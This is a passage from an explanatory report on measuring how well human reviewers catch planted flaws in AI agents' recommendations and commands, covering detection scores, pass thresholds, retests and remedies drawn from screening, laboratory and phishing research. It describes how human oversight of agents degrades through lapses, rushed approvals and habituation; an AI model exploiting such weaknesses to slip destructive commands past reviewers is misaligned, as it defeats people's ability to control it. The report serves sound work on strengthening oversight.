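*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews in which 400 people checked code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, the time before a verdict rose about 3.5-fold, yet they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines and approved more of the changes. The paper suggests that the changes spent longer waiting in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. Fewer comments could also mean that reviewers had learned which faults matter. Without planted faults, the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

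*Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that review time has no clear meaning in signal detection theory either. Someone may be quick because the flaw is obvious or because they didn't look for one. Review time is more informative when considered with the decision. A clerk who spends 40 seconds on most refunds but misses flaws mainly in those approved within five seconds is probably approving some without checking them.

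Testers can learn a little more from requests for evidence, because they know which record contains the decisive fact. A clerk who never opened the delivery record could not have noticed that the coat came back late. If the clerk opened it and still approved the refund, they more likely miscounted the days or misunderstood the rule.

Opening a record doesn't prove that anyone read it, and in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers often ran checks that couldn't expose the flaw. A log of tests would also miss cases like that of one participant, who resolved a silent defect just by reading the code.

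Time and requests therefore work better as explanations of a score than as part of it. If clerks earned points for opening records, they would soon open every record whether they needed it or not.

### Weighting by severity

A supervisor who misses four trivial flaws and one who misses four disasters can have the same catch rate. The tester can allow for this by giving each seeded item a weight:

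weighted catch rate = total weight of the items caught / total weight of all seeded items.

Suppose the 20 seeded items are 10 minor flaws weighted 1, 7 serious ones weighted 5 and 3 severe ones weighted 20, for a total of 105. Two clerks each catch 16 of the 20, an unweighted catch rate of 80%. The clerk who misses four minor flaws scores 101/105, or 96%, and the one who misses one minor flaw and all three severe ones scores 44/105, or 42%.

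For refunds, the weight could be the money at risk, but other harms require judgement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses an AI model to rate the severity of each agent error from 0 to 10, then groups the ratings into low, medium and high. An expert panel could rate seeded items the same way, as long as it does so before anyone takes the test.

Weighting makes the score depend heavily on a few items. In the example, missing one severe flaw lowers the score by 19 percentage points, so a brief lapse in attention can spoil an otherwise good result. The tester should also report the plain catch rate at each level of severity, and keep d′ unweighted because its formula counts every item once.

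Severe errors may also be easier to see, which would inflate the weighted rate. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

### Scores of 0% and 100%

d′ has no finite value when a supervisor catches every flaw or never rejects a sound item, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items, separately for seeded and sound items. A supervisor who catches all 20 seeded items and rejects none of the 200 sound ones then has adjusted rejection rates of 20.5/21 and 0.5/201, which give a d′ of 4.79.

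Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this correction recommend applying it to everyone, including people without extreme scores. The correction lowers supervisor A's d′ from 2.49 to 2.42 and B's from 1.37 to 1.31. It also makes the highest possible score depend on the test's length. With half as many items, a perfect supervisor would score only 4.27, so the tester should compare corrected scores only between tests of the same length.

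The correction distorts d′ when there are far more sound items than seeded ones. A clerk who approves all 220 items gets corrected rates of 0.5/21 and 0.5/201, and so a d′ of 0.83, despite showing no ability to tell the two kinds apart. One who rejects everything gets −0.83. Most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0% or both are 100%, and the tester should do the same. A clerk who rejects just one or two items will still get a misleading score, so the tester should also report the two uncorrected rates.

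### Where the model fits badly

Signal detection theory places all flaws on a single scale of suspicion, but a clerk may be good at catching one type and bad at catching another. Someone who catches all ten wrong amounts, misses all ten refunds that should have been exchanges and wrongly rejects 5% of sound items has an overall d′ of 1.64, which doesn't describe their skill at catching either type. The tester should calculate a separate score for each type of flaw, taking the false rejection rate from the sound items matched to that type.

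Code and commands may need separate scores too. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. These figures are self-reported, but they give no reason to assume that someone who is good at reviewing code is also careful with approval prompts.

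The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed items as among sound ones. This is doubtful in a test that mixes blatant and subtle flaws. If the assumption is wrong, d′ will change when a supervisor merely becomes more or less willing to reject. Testers can detect this problem from graded answers, but not from accept-or-reject answers alone.

Unread items distort both numbers. If a clerk starts approving every second item without reading it, the catch rate may fall from 80% to 40% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 5%. d′ then drops from 2.12 to 1.39 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.95. The clerk seems to have become worse at telling flawed items from sound ones and more reluctant to reject, although neither has changed for the items the clerk still reads. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), a study of online monitoring,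 treats such lapses of attention as a third possible reason why people catch less over time. A tester can estimate lapses from the most obvious flaws. If a clerk approves half of the $1,800 refunds for $180 coats, the clerk is probably not reading about half of the items.

The low catch rate in Anthropic's trial probably reflects lapses too. With an assumed false rejection rate of 3%, it implies a d′ of only about 0.8, which is implausibly low for people reading clearly dangerous commands. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% during a session is harder to interpret. Reluctance to reject would lower both catches and false rejections, whereas a loss of ability would lower catches but raise false rejections. But if people reject only about 3% of sound items at the start, a fall in false rejections would be hard to detect.

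The theory also assumes a fixed amount of evidence, but supervisors decide how much to collect. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. A clerk who expects few flaws may sensibly stop looking after ten seconds, as in Lijo's model. Stopping early lowers d′ as well as the catch rate, because the clerk has less evidence. The tester can measure this effect by giving clerks a similar set of items with no time pressure and telling them to check each one fully. If d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.5, the clerks can recognise the flaws, and the employer should look at workload and incentives before paying for more training.

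## Setting a pass threshold

Suppose a refund clerk catches 16 of 20 seeded items, a catch rate of 80%. To decide whether the clerk should go on approving refunds, the shop needs a pass threshold, the lowest score at which it judges a supervisor or a whole review process adequate. It also needs a limit on false rejections.

A tester can base the pass threshold on the harm that missed flaws would cause, on experts' judgment of what a competent supervisor should score, on what competent supervisors actually score, or on how well an alternative, such as an automatic check, performs.

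### Starting from the harm

The expected daily loss from missed flaws is

loss = N × f × (1 − C) × L,

where N is the number of recommendations a day, f is the share that are flawed, C is the catch rate and L is the average cost of a miss. Suppose the shop's 20 clerks each review 50 recommendations a day, one in 200 is flawed, and each bad refund costs $180. If nobody checked, five bad refunds a day would cost $900. With a catch rate of 80%, one gets through and costs $180. If the shop will accept a loss of at most $90 a day, the clerks must catch

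1 − 90 / 900 = 90%.

This is the only method that ties the threshold to the employer's potential losses. But the employer rarely has good estimates of the numbers it requires, and the resulting threshold depends heavily on the share of real recommendations that are flawed.

| Recommendations that are flawed | Daily loss if nobody checked | Catch rate needed to keep the loss to $90 |
|---|---|---|
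| 0.1% | $180 | 50% |
| 0.5% | $900 | 90% |
| 1% | $1,800 | 95% |
| 5% | $9,000 | 99% |

The shop could estimate that share by having an expert recheck a random sample of real refunds. If the expert found 10 bad ones in 2,000, the true share could plausibly be between 0.24% and 0.92%, and the required catch rate between 79% and 95%.

An average can also hide the risk of a ruinous loss. A certain loss of $90 a day and a one-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $90,000 have the same expected cost, but a small shop might survive only the first. Where a single miss could be ruinous, the employer should limit the probability of a miss instead of the average cost.

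Sometimes no realistic catch rate is high enough. Suppose a company's agents ask to run 20,000 commands a day, one in 100,000 would destroy valuable data, and each loss costs $50,000. Without checks, the expected loss is $10,000 a day. Supervisors would have to catch 99% of the destructive commands to reduce it to $100. Anthropic's testers caught 14%, and even the radiologists who knew they were reading a research set caught only 88% of the cancers.

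Adding an automatic check may not be enough. If software stops 89% of the destructive commands, as it did in Anthropic's trial, people still have to catch 91% of what it lets through. The testers in that trial caught 5%. The company would do better to reduce the other numbers in the formula. Good backups might cut the cost of a destructive command from $50,000 to $500, and the company would then meet its limit even if supervisors caught nothing.

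False rejections can also make a limit impossible to meet. If each wrongly rejected refund costs the shop $2 in extra handling, and clerks reject 5% of the 995 sound recommendations a day, the false rejections cost about $100 a day. If the $90 limit covers both kinds of error, the shop can't meet it even if clerks catch every flawed recommendation.

### Asking experts about each item

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is common in professional licensing exams. A panel of judges who know the job first agrees on a description of a borderline supervisor, someone only just good enough to do it. Each judge then estimates, for each item, the chance that this person would catch the flaw. The tester averages the judges' estimates for each item and adds up the averages.

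| Flaws in the refund test | Items | Average estimate | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy**, such as $1,800 for a $180 coat | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| **Medium**, such as the wrong customer | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| **Hard**, such as a late return | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| **Total** | 20 | | 14.75 |

The pass mark here would be 15 out of 20. The method adjusts for difficulty, so a harder version of the test gets a lower pass mark. The panel can also explain the pass mark, item by item, to anyone who fails.

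However, the judges know where each flaw is, which makes it look easier to spot than it was for the clerk. Pilot results help correct this. If the judges expect 75% of borderline clerks to catch a flaw that only 40% of experienced clerks caught in the pilot, they should reconsider their estimate. A deeper problem is that the judges estimate what a passable clerk can do, which may not be enough to keep losses down.

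### Using the scores of competent peers

The shop could instead give the test to clerks it already considers competent and set the pass mark at a score that nine in ten of them reach. This avoids setting a mark that no good clerk can reach, and the shop doesn't have to guess how hypothetical clerks would score.

A mark based on peers' scores doesn't show whether the whole group is poor. If the typical person stops one dangerous command in seven, someone who stops one in seven is average. The shop would also have to identify competent clerks before it has a test, and it can't do that from approval records. Resetting the mark each year to fail the lowest tenth would be worse, because two of the 20 clerks would fail however good they had all become.

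### Comparing the supervisor with an alternative

An employer can compare the supervisor's performance with that of an automatic check, or with the same person's performance without the agent's advice. A clerk who misses late returns that a simple comparison of dates would catch is the wrong safeguard for late returns. If clerks make more mistakes with the agent's recommendations than when they decide from the order record alone, the recommendations are doing harm.

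A supervisor can beat a poor alternative and still be inadequate. Supervisors can also be useful even if they catch fewer flaws than the alternative does. For example, if software catches 80% of all flaws, a clerk who catches only 30% may still be worth having if that includes half of the flaws the software misses. The fairest comparison therefore uses items that the software has already let through.

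Comparing two catch rates also takes many items, because both rates are uncertain. A tester needs about 290 items per rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%.

The harm calculation should usually come first, because it can show that even the best available people aren't good enough. Expert estimates and peer scores can then show whether the required rate is realistic.

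### How many items a pass mark needs

A short test often passes the wrong people. Suppose the shop wants clerks who catch at least 90% of flaws and sets the pass mark at 9 out of 10. If p is a clerk's true catch rate, the chance of passing is

10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰.

The first term is the chance of exactly one miss, and the second is the chance of none. A clerk whose true catch rate is 80% passes about 38% of the time, while one whose rate is 95% passes about 91% of the time. Longer tests with the same 90% pass mark separate the two much better.

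| True catch rate | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 18 of 20 | Passes with 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| 95% | 91% | 92% | 96% |

Suppose half of the candidates truly catch 95% of flawed recommendations and half catch 80%. The weaker half would make up 29% of those who pass the ten-item test and 5% of those who pass the 50-item test.

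At any practical test length, whether a clerk close to the pass mark passes still depends on luck. A shop that has to keep out anyone below 90% could raise the mark to 48 out of 50. A clerk who catches 90% of flawed recommendations would then pass only 11% of the time, but one who catches 95% would fail nearly half the time. The choice depends on whether a wrong pass or a wrong fail does more damage.

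If the test allows no misses, the calculation is simpler. Someone with a true catch rate of p catches n items in a row with probability pⁿ. To be 95% confident that a supervisor with a perfect score catches more than p, the tester needs enough items that

pⁿ ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches more than 90% of flaws, a test needs 29 flawed items, and the supervisor must catch them all. Someone who catches only 90% of flaws would have less than a one-in-20 chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

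| Catch rate to demonstrate | Items needed, with no misses | Chance that someone who truly catches 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

These tests often fail competent supervisors. A clerk who truly catches 95% of flaws is above the 90% threshold but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. The tester can allow a miss or two by using more items. One miss in 46 items, or two in 61, is about as strong evidence of a 90% catch rate as none in 29. The same clerk would pass the 61-item test 41% of the time.

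These figures hold only if each item is a separate piece of evidence. If ten of the items were late returns and a clerk didn't know the 30-day rule, the clerk would probably miss all ten, and the tester would learn little more than from one item.

### Pass marks in medical laboratories

American medical laboratories must undergo regular proficiency testing, in which they analyse samples from an outside programme that compares their answers with a reference. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the pass mark at 80% for most types of test. The pass mark is 100% for blood grouping, matching donors to patients and detecting unexpected antibodies, presumably because an error in these tests could kill someone.

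In toxicology, for example, laboratories receive at least five samples for each substance, at least three times a year. A laboratory that is right only 55% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all five right. A pass mark of 100% therefore mainly reflects how seriously regulators take errors, and meeting it doesn't show that a laboratory rarely makes them.

The rules partly make up for small tests by repeating them. A laboratory that fails once must correct the problem and keep a record of what it did for two years. It has performed "unsuccessfully" only if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. The effect of this rule over a year of three rounds, with five samples in each, is easy to calculate:

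| Samples the laboratory truly gets right | Fails a given round | Fails at least two of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 60% | 66% | 74% |

Most bad laboratories are penalized, but good ones almost never are. A laboratory that loses its certification for a test stays suspended for at least six months, and the Code requires it to pass two rounds in a row before the government will consider reinstating it.

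Laboratories might take special care over these samples, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the scheme, requires in *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* that staff test them in the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' samples. An employer could similarly forbid clerks to ask a colleague about a test item unless they would also ask about an ordinary refund.

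### The cytology test

People who examine Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, have to pass an individual test every year. They need a score of at least 90% to pass, and the consequences grow with each failure.

| Attempt | Slides | Time allowed | If the score is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 hours | Retest within 45 days |
| Second | 10 | 2 hours | Remedial training, and somebody re-examines all the person's slides until they pass the next test |
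| Third | 20 | 4 hours | The person stops examining slides, takes at least 35 hours of training and must pass another 20-slide test |

The scoring depends on how serious an error is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a right answer on the ten-slide test earns 10 points, while calling a severe lesion or cancer normal loses 5. One such mistake limits the score to 85%, which is a fail. Calling a mild lesion normal earns 0 points, so a person who makes that mistake once can still score 90% and pass. Cytotechnologists, who usually examine a slide first, get 5 points for calling a normal slide abnormal, so they can make that mistake twice and still pass.

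This combines a pass mark with severity neatly, but it makes the result depend on very few slides. If a set contains three severe cases, someone who recognises 90% of such cases has a 27% chance of missing at least one and failing. The regulations reduce the risk of unfair failures by requiring three physicians to agree on every slide and a biopsy to confirm the abnormal ones, and the early retest also helps.

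### Airport rules

Public airport rules are much vaguer about the pass mark. In the United States, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires an annual evaluation of every screener, as well as operational tests, but sets no pass mark for either. Screeners who fail an operational test get remedial training, and those whose annual record is unsatisfactory can't stay in the job.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires screeners to show that they can do their work "to an acceptable level" and leaves national authorities to define that level. Since January 2026, it has required a standardised test with images of varying difficulty, covering every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. Any institute that runs the certification for the authority must be independent of the companies that employ the screeners. Screeners who don't pass recertification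 within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose their authorisation.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes a pass-or-fail exam in *The Digital National X-Ray Competency Test* (2023) but does not publish the pass mark. Screeners must also meet a standard for threat image projection where the rules require it. The authority treats it as malpractice to use the exam for training, share its images or keep count of them.

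Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify what share of flawed recommendations a human supervisor must catch, so employers can't take a pass threshold from it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies each use their own metrics to report on human review. Regulators would need a common reporting standard before they could set a common pass threshold, because a 90% catch rate on easy flaws is not comparable to 90% on hard ones.

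### How many items make one person's score reliable

Airports have far more data on individual screeners than anyone has on individual supervisors of AI agents. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They split each screener's results in half and checked how well the halves agreed.

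From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation is due to chance. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

| Reliability | Projected threats each screener must see (average over eight half-years) | Range |
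|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 |

The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which was enough for 0.8. No screener saw the 728 needed for 0.9 in the last half-year.

The required number rose because the screeners' scores rose. As the average catch rate climbed past 90%, most scores clustered near the top, which made it harder to tell screeners apart. The scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to know the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

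Hofer and Schwaninger found a similar problem in 2005. In cabin baggage screening, which used an easy set of images, 333 screeners' scores from different periods correlated at no more than 0.58, even with seven months of data. For checked baggage, 74 screeners saw harder images, each prepared in advance as a complete bag. Their scores reached a reliability of 0.70 after one month and over 0.9 after six. The prepared images probably helped because a given threat always appeared in the same bag and position, so each item's difficulty depended less on luck.

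Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of items. With 20 items, it predicts a reliability of only 0.27 for the screeners' scores. Refund clerks may need fewer items, because screeners are selected and trained and so probably differ less from one another. If clerks' true catch rates averaged 60% and typically varied by 20 percentage points, 20 items would give a reliability of about 0.8. The shop can estimate the reliability of its own test by splitting its pilot results into halves and comparing clerks' scores on each.

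Reliability measures how well a test ranks people, while the earlier pass-mark calculations estimate how often a fixed mark misclassifies someone. An employer needs both to make a decision about one clerk. If all the clerks truly catch between 94% and 96% of flaws, a 50-item test will rank them almost at random, but a pass mark of 45 will correctly pass nearly all of them.

### What a pass shows

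A pass shows that a supervisor detected these kinds of flaw, at this prevalence and workload, at the time of the test. The shop should record those conditions with the score. For example, a clerk might have caught 27 of 30 planted flaws (late returns, wrong amounts and wrong customers) in March, when one in every 20 recommendations was flawed and the clerk made 30 decisions an hour. The clerk's true catch rate under those conditions is probably between 74% and 98%. The test didn't include excessive permissions, so the score doesn't show whether the clerk would catch them. The clerk would probably also catch a smaller share of flaws at 60 decisions an hour after Christmas.

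Airport screening provides some evidence of how well test scores carry over to real threats. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected threats with the results of about 1,200 covert tests that used real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items on average. A screener whose score on projected threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item, which corresponds to a catch rate of roughly 85%.

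The scores therefore identify better screeners, but screeners caught a higher share of projected threats than of threats in the covert tests. The researchers warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% will find 90% of actual threats. They also mention an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the link may be weaker elsewhere.

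An employer can allow for this difference when setting the pass mark. Suppose the harm calculation requires clerks to catch 90% of the agent's real mistakes at work, and they catch about ten percentage points fewer of those than of the planted ones. The clerks would then have to catch nearly all the planted mistakes in the test. If the mark is already that high, it is better to make the planted mistakes harder to spot than to raise the mark further.

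### Separate marks for individuals and teams

The shop's losses depend on all the refunds that get through, so the harm calculation gives a threshold for the team. The shop also needs an individual pass mark to decide who may do the work.

If 18 of the 20 clerks each catch 95% of flaws and the other two each catch 45%, the team averages 90% and meets its target, but those two clerks account for 55% of the flaws the team misses. If every clerk only just meets an individual mark of 80%, nobody fails, but the team misses twice as many flaws as the shop can accept.

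Team thresholds are much easier to test. If each of the 20 clerks reviews 15 seeded items, the team reviews 300. That is enough to demonstrate a 99% catch rate if nobody misses any, or to measure a rate of about 90% to within 3 or 4 percentage points. But 15 items are too few to learn much about any one clerk. The shop should therefore decide in advance to use the pooled result only for the team. Otherwise, a manager may draw conclusions about individual clerks from one or two misses.

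### Retests and expiry

Every extra attempt makes the pass mark easier to reach by luck. A clerk who truly catches 80% of flaws has a 38% chance of scoring at least 9 out of 10 on the first attempt, 61% within two attempts and 76% within three. The shop should fix the number of attempts before the first test and use new items each time. It should also make retests longer, as the cytology rules do for the third attempt. On a 50-item retest with a pass mark of 45, that clerk would have only a 5% chance of passing, unless training had improved the clerk's checking.

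A pass should also expire. The cytology test is annual, and UK airport screeners must recertify within 13 months. The UK's retained version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows X-ray operators up to three years between certifications but requires an evaluation of each screener's performance every six months.

For supervisors of AI agents, a fixed period isn't enough, because the agent may change several times a year. A new version may make fewer of the mistakes the clerks have learned to spot and more of other kinds. A redesigned approval screen, a new refund policy or a much heavier workload can also make an old score irrelevant. Retesting every clerk after each change would be expensive, but the shop could give the team 100 new items, five to each clerk, within a week or two of the change. That would measure a 90% catch rate to within about 6 points, which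 is precise enough to detect a fall to 75%. If the rate had fallen that far, the shop could call everyone back for a full test.

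## Acting on the results

Suppose a shop needs its refund clerks to catch 80% of flawed recommendations and they catch 45%. A training course would help only the clerks who don't know what a bad refund looks like. Others may have stopped paying attention, may be unable to see the fact that reveals the flaw on their screens, or may lack the time or authority to object.

### Finding the cause of a low score

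The tester should check the items before blaming anyone, because a few hard ones can lower a whole team's score. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its staff ten different fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports that the least convincing email fooled 1.8% of recipients and the most convincing 30.8%. The tester should re-examine the items if most of the shop's clerks missed the same few, but the items are probably fine if two clerks account for most of the misses.

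Technical faults can also look like human error. In the San Diego trial, a misconfigured filter quarantined nearly all the fake emails meant for some staff in two of the months. Microsoft's software also opened some links automatically, and the researchers had to remove those visits so they didn't count as staff failures.

Once the items and the log are in order, the tester can give clerks new items of the same kinds under easier conditions and see when the catch rate jumps. Three teams that all catch 45% at work might respond like this:

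| | At work | No time limit | No time limit, and the deciding fact beside the recommendation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 45% | 85% | 90% | Lack of attention, time or authority |
| **Team B** | 45% | 50% | 85% | Information missing from the screen |
| **Team C** | 45% | 50% | 55% | Lack of knowledge |

Team C's clerks can see that the coat came back after 36 days but still approve the refund, so they probably don't know the 30-day rule. Team A's clerks know the rule and can find the date. To learn why they still miss flaws at work, the tester can compare their results in busy and quiet hours. If they miss just as many flaws when the queue is short, lack of time isn't the main problem.

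Lack of authority is harder to spot, because a clerk who rejects freely in an exercise may approve the same refund at work to avoid an argument with the manager. One sign is that a clerk opens the delivery record, spends time on it and approves the refund anyway. The shop could also let clerks escalate with one click, without giving a reason, for a few weeks. If they then escalate many more flawed refunds, the effort or fear of objecting was probably holding them back.

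### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| **Missing information** | Put the deciding fact beside the recommendation |
| **Lack of knowledge** | Teach the rule, and have clerks decide some refunds without the agent |
| **Lack of attention** | Reduce the number of approvals, schedule breaks and rotate clerks to other work |
| **Lack of time** | Lower the quota or add staff |
| **Lack of authority** | Make escalation easy, and stop rewarding clerks for fast approvals |

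Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a missed test item could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, and they collect many such remedies from research on automation. The employer can't tell from a single miss which of these to choose, and a break won't help a clerk who doesn't know the 30-day rule.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls may therefore benefit more from an hour set aside for refunds than from a training course.

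Employers easily underestimate how much time checking takes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The example is hypothetical, but a bank that had planned only for the three minutes of preparation would put its reviewers under pressure to skim.

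Better evidence supports changing what people see. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company, each of whom received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short warning above each fake email, a third a detailed warning and a third no warning. Employees with no warning clicked 3,964 times, those with the short warning 1,427 times and those with the detailed warning 1,289 times. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

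But the company put these warnings only on the fake emails, not on the real messages that its filter flagged as suspicious, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a fake. A refund screen that marked possible late returns would also mark some valid refunds, and clerks might come to ignore the mark. The shop should measure the false rejection rate along with the catch rate when it tries a new screen.

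Low scorers tend to improve on a retest whatever the remedy, because some of them were unlucky the first time. If all 20 clerks truly catch 80% of flaws, two or three of them will score 6 or lower on a ten-item test, and they will average 8 on the next one without any training. A manager who sent those clerks on a course would think it had worked. To find out whether it had, the shop could train a randomly chosen half of the low scorers first and retest everyone.

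### Do tests make people more careful?

Airports would be a natural place to test whether planted errors improve vigilance, because threat image projection gives screeners feedback within seconds. Screeners' scores rose at the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied, but every screener saw projected threats, so there was no comparison group to show whether the projections caused the rise. The 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues don't show this effect separately either, because they combined feedback with bursts of frequent targets.

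Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to the work of supervising an agent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants had the alarm fail to report a fault, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced a failure later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults when it did not go off. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

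The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest improvement in how people handled wrong diagnoses. Still, its result is a reason to doubt that practice on one kind of failure protects against another. Most seeded tests resemble the wrong diagnosis, because the supervisor has to notice that the agent's recommendation is wrong. A clerk who learns from a debriefing to check delivery dates may still approve refunds to the wrong customer.

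In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure. Failures affected people's later behaviour more than good experiences with the aid did. If the same is true of AI agents, a few planted errors could offset the effect of a long run of correct recommendations, at least for a while.

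### Lessons from fake phishing emails

The largest trials of planted errors have used phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link has in effect missed a planted error, and many companies immediately send that person to a page of advice. In the study by Lain and colleagues, only a random half of the employees saw such a page after falling for a fake email.

The training page seemed to make things worse. In the training half, 801 employees (about 11%) clicked on two or more of the eight emails, compared with 647 (about 9%) in the other half. The researchers suspect that the page gave employees a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to the survey completed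 it. Employees could also close the page without reading it, and compulsory training might have worked better.

The San Diego trial found a small benefit from training. It randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message, while those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training page. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% were completed.

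People who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. Ho and colleagues note that this may be a selection effect, since people who finish training may be more careful to begin with. People who completed more sessions with the static pages were more likely to fail later. The trial found no clear link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

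The training may matter less than the reminder that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues report that in a smaller follow-up study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning them of consequences for future failures. For the refund shop, a short message to the whole team may be worth trying before a course. It would also reach the clerks who happened to catch that week's planted refund. In a typical San Diego exercise, about 10% of staff clicked, so about 90% received no training that month.

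Every group in the two large phishing trials received fake emails, so the trials cannot show whether being tested keeps people alert. They show only that a page of advice after a miss adds little or possibly does harm. They also measured clicks on fake emails rather than clicks on real attacks. Refund clerks may learn more than these trials suggest, because reviewing is their job and the shop can require them to attend a debriefing.

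Hunter and colleagues suggest that their proposed trial with medical students could include a group that receives the deliberately wrong advice but no feedback. Comparing this group with the drilled group would show the effect of the feedback, and comparing it with the group that gets ordinary AI advice would show the effect of the planted errors alone. The refund shop could run a simpler version by giving feedback to ten randomly chosen clerks and withholding it from the other ten until the end of the round. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the shop would need at least 150 new items for each group.

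Praise for catching a flaw may work better than a lesson after missing one. Lain and colleagues found that employees who were told they had correctly reported an email went on to report more suspicious emails than those who got no such feedback. The comparison slightly favours the feedback because the group without it included some people who had reported only harmless emails.

### Learning from results alone

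A cheaper option is to let supervisors learn from how their decisions turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

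In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
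|---|---|---|
| **Drug works: share treated** | 89% | 56% |
| **Drug works: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50)** | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Drug does nothing: share treated** | 78% | 37% |
| **Drug does nothing: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0)** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels looked right because the physicians followed them. The treatment rates in the first experiment suggest that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, because the physicians gave an effective drug to more of the first group. To expose the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Similarly, if clerks always refuse the refunds that the agent calls suspicious, they will never see that most of those customers were honest.

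The experiments were deliberately artificial. The physicians had no medical history to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated, so trusting it at the start was reasonable. No comparison group received labels from a human colleague, so the results don't show that people defer to AI in particular. Still, they are a good reason for testers, who know which seeded recommendation was wrong and why, to tell supervisors directly instead of leaving them to work it out from a list of outcomes.

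Asking people to check more may not help much. In *Confirmation Bias*, online research made freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues found the same in a later group who could earn an extra $15 per correct answer. A list of AI-written research questions did not improve the freelancers' accuracy, and experts judged that only about 40% of those questions were likely to help a non-expert.

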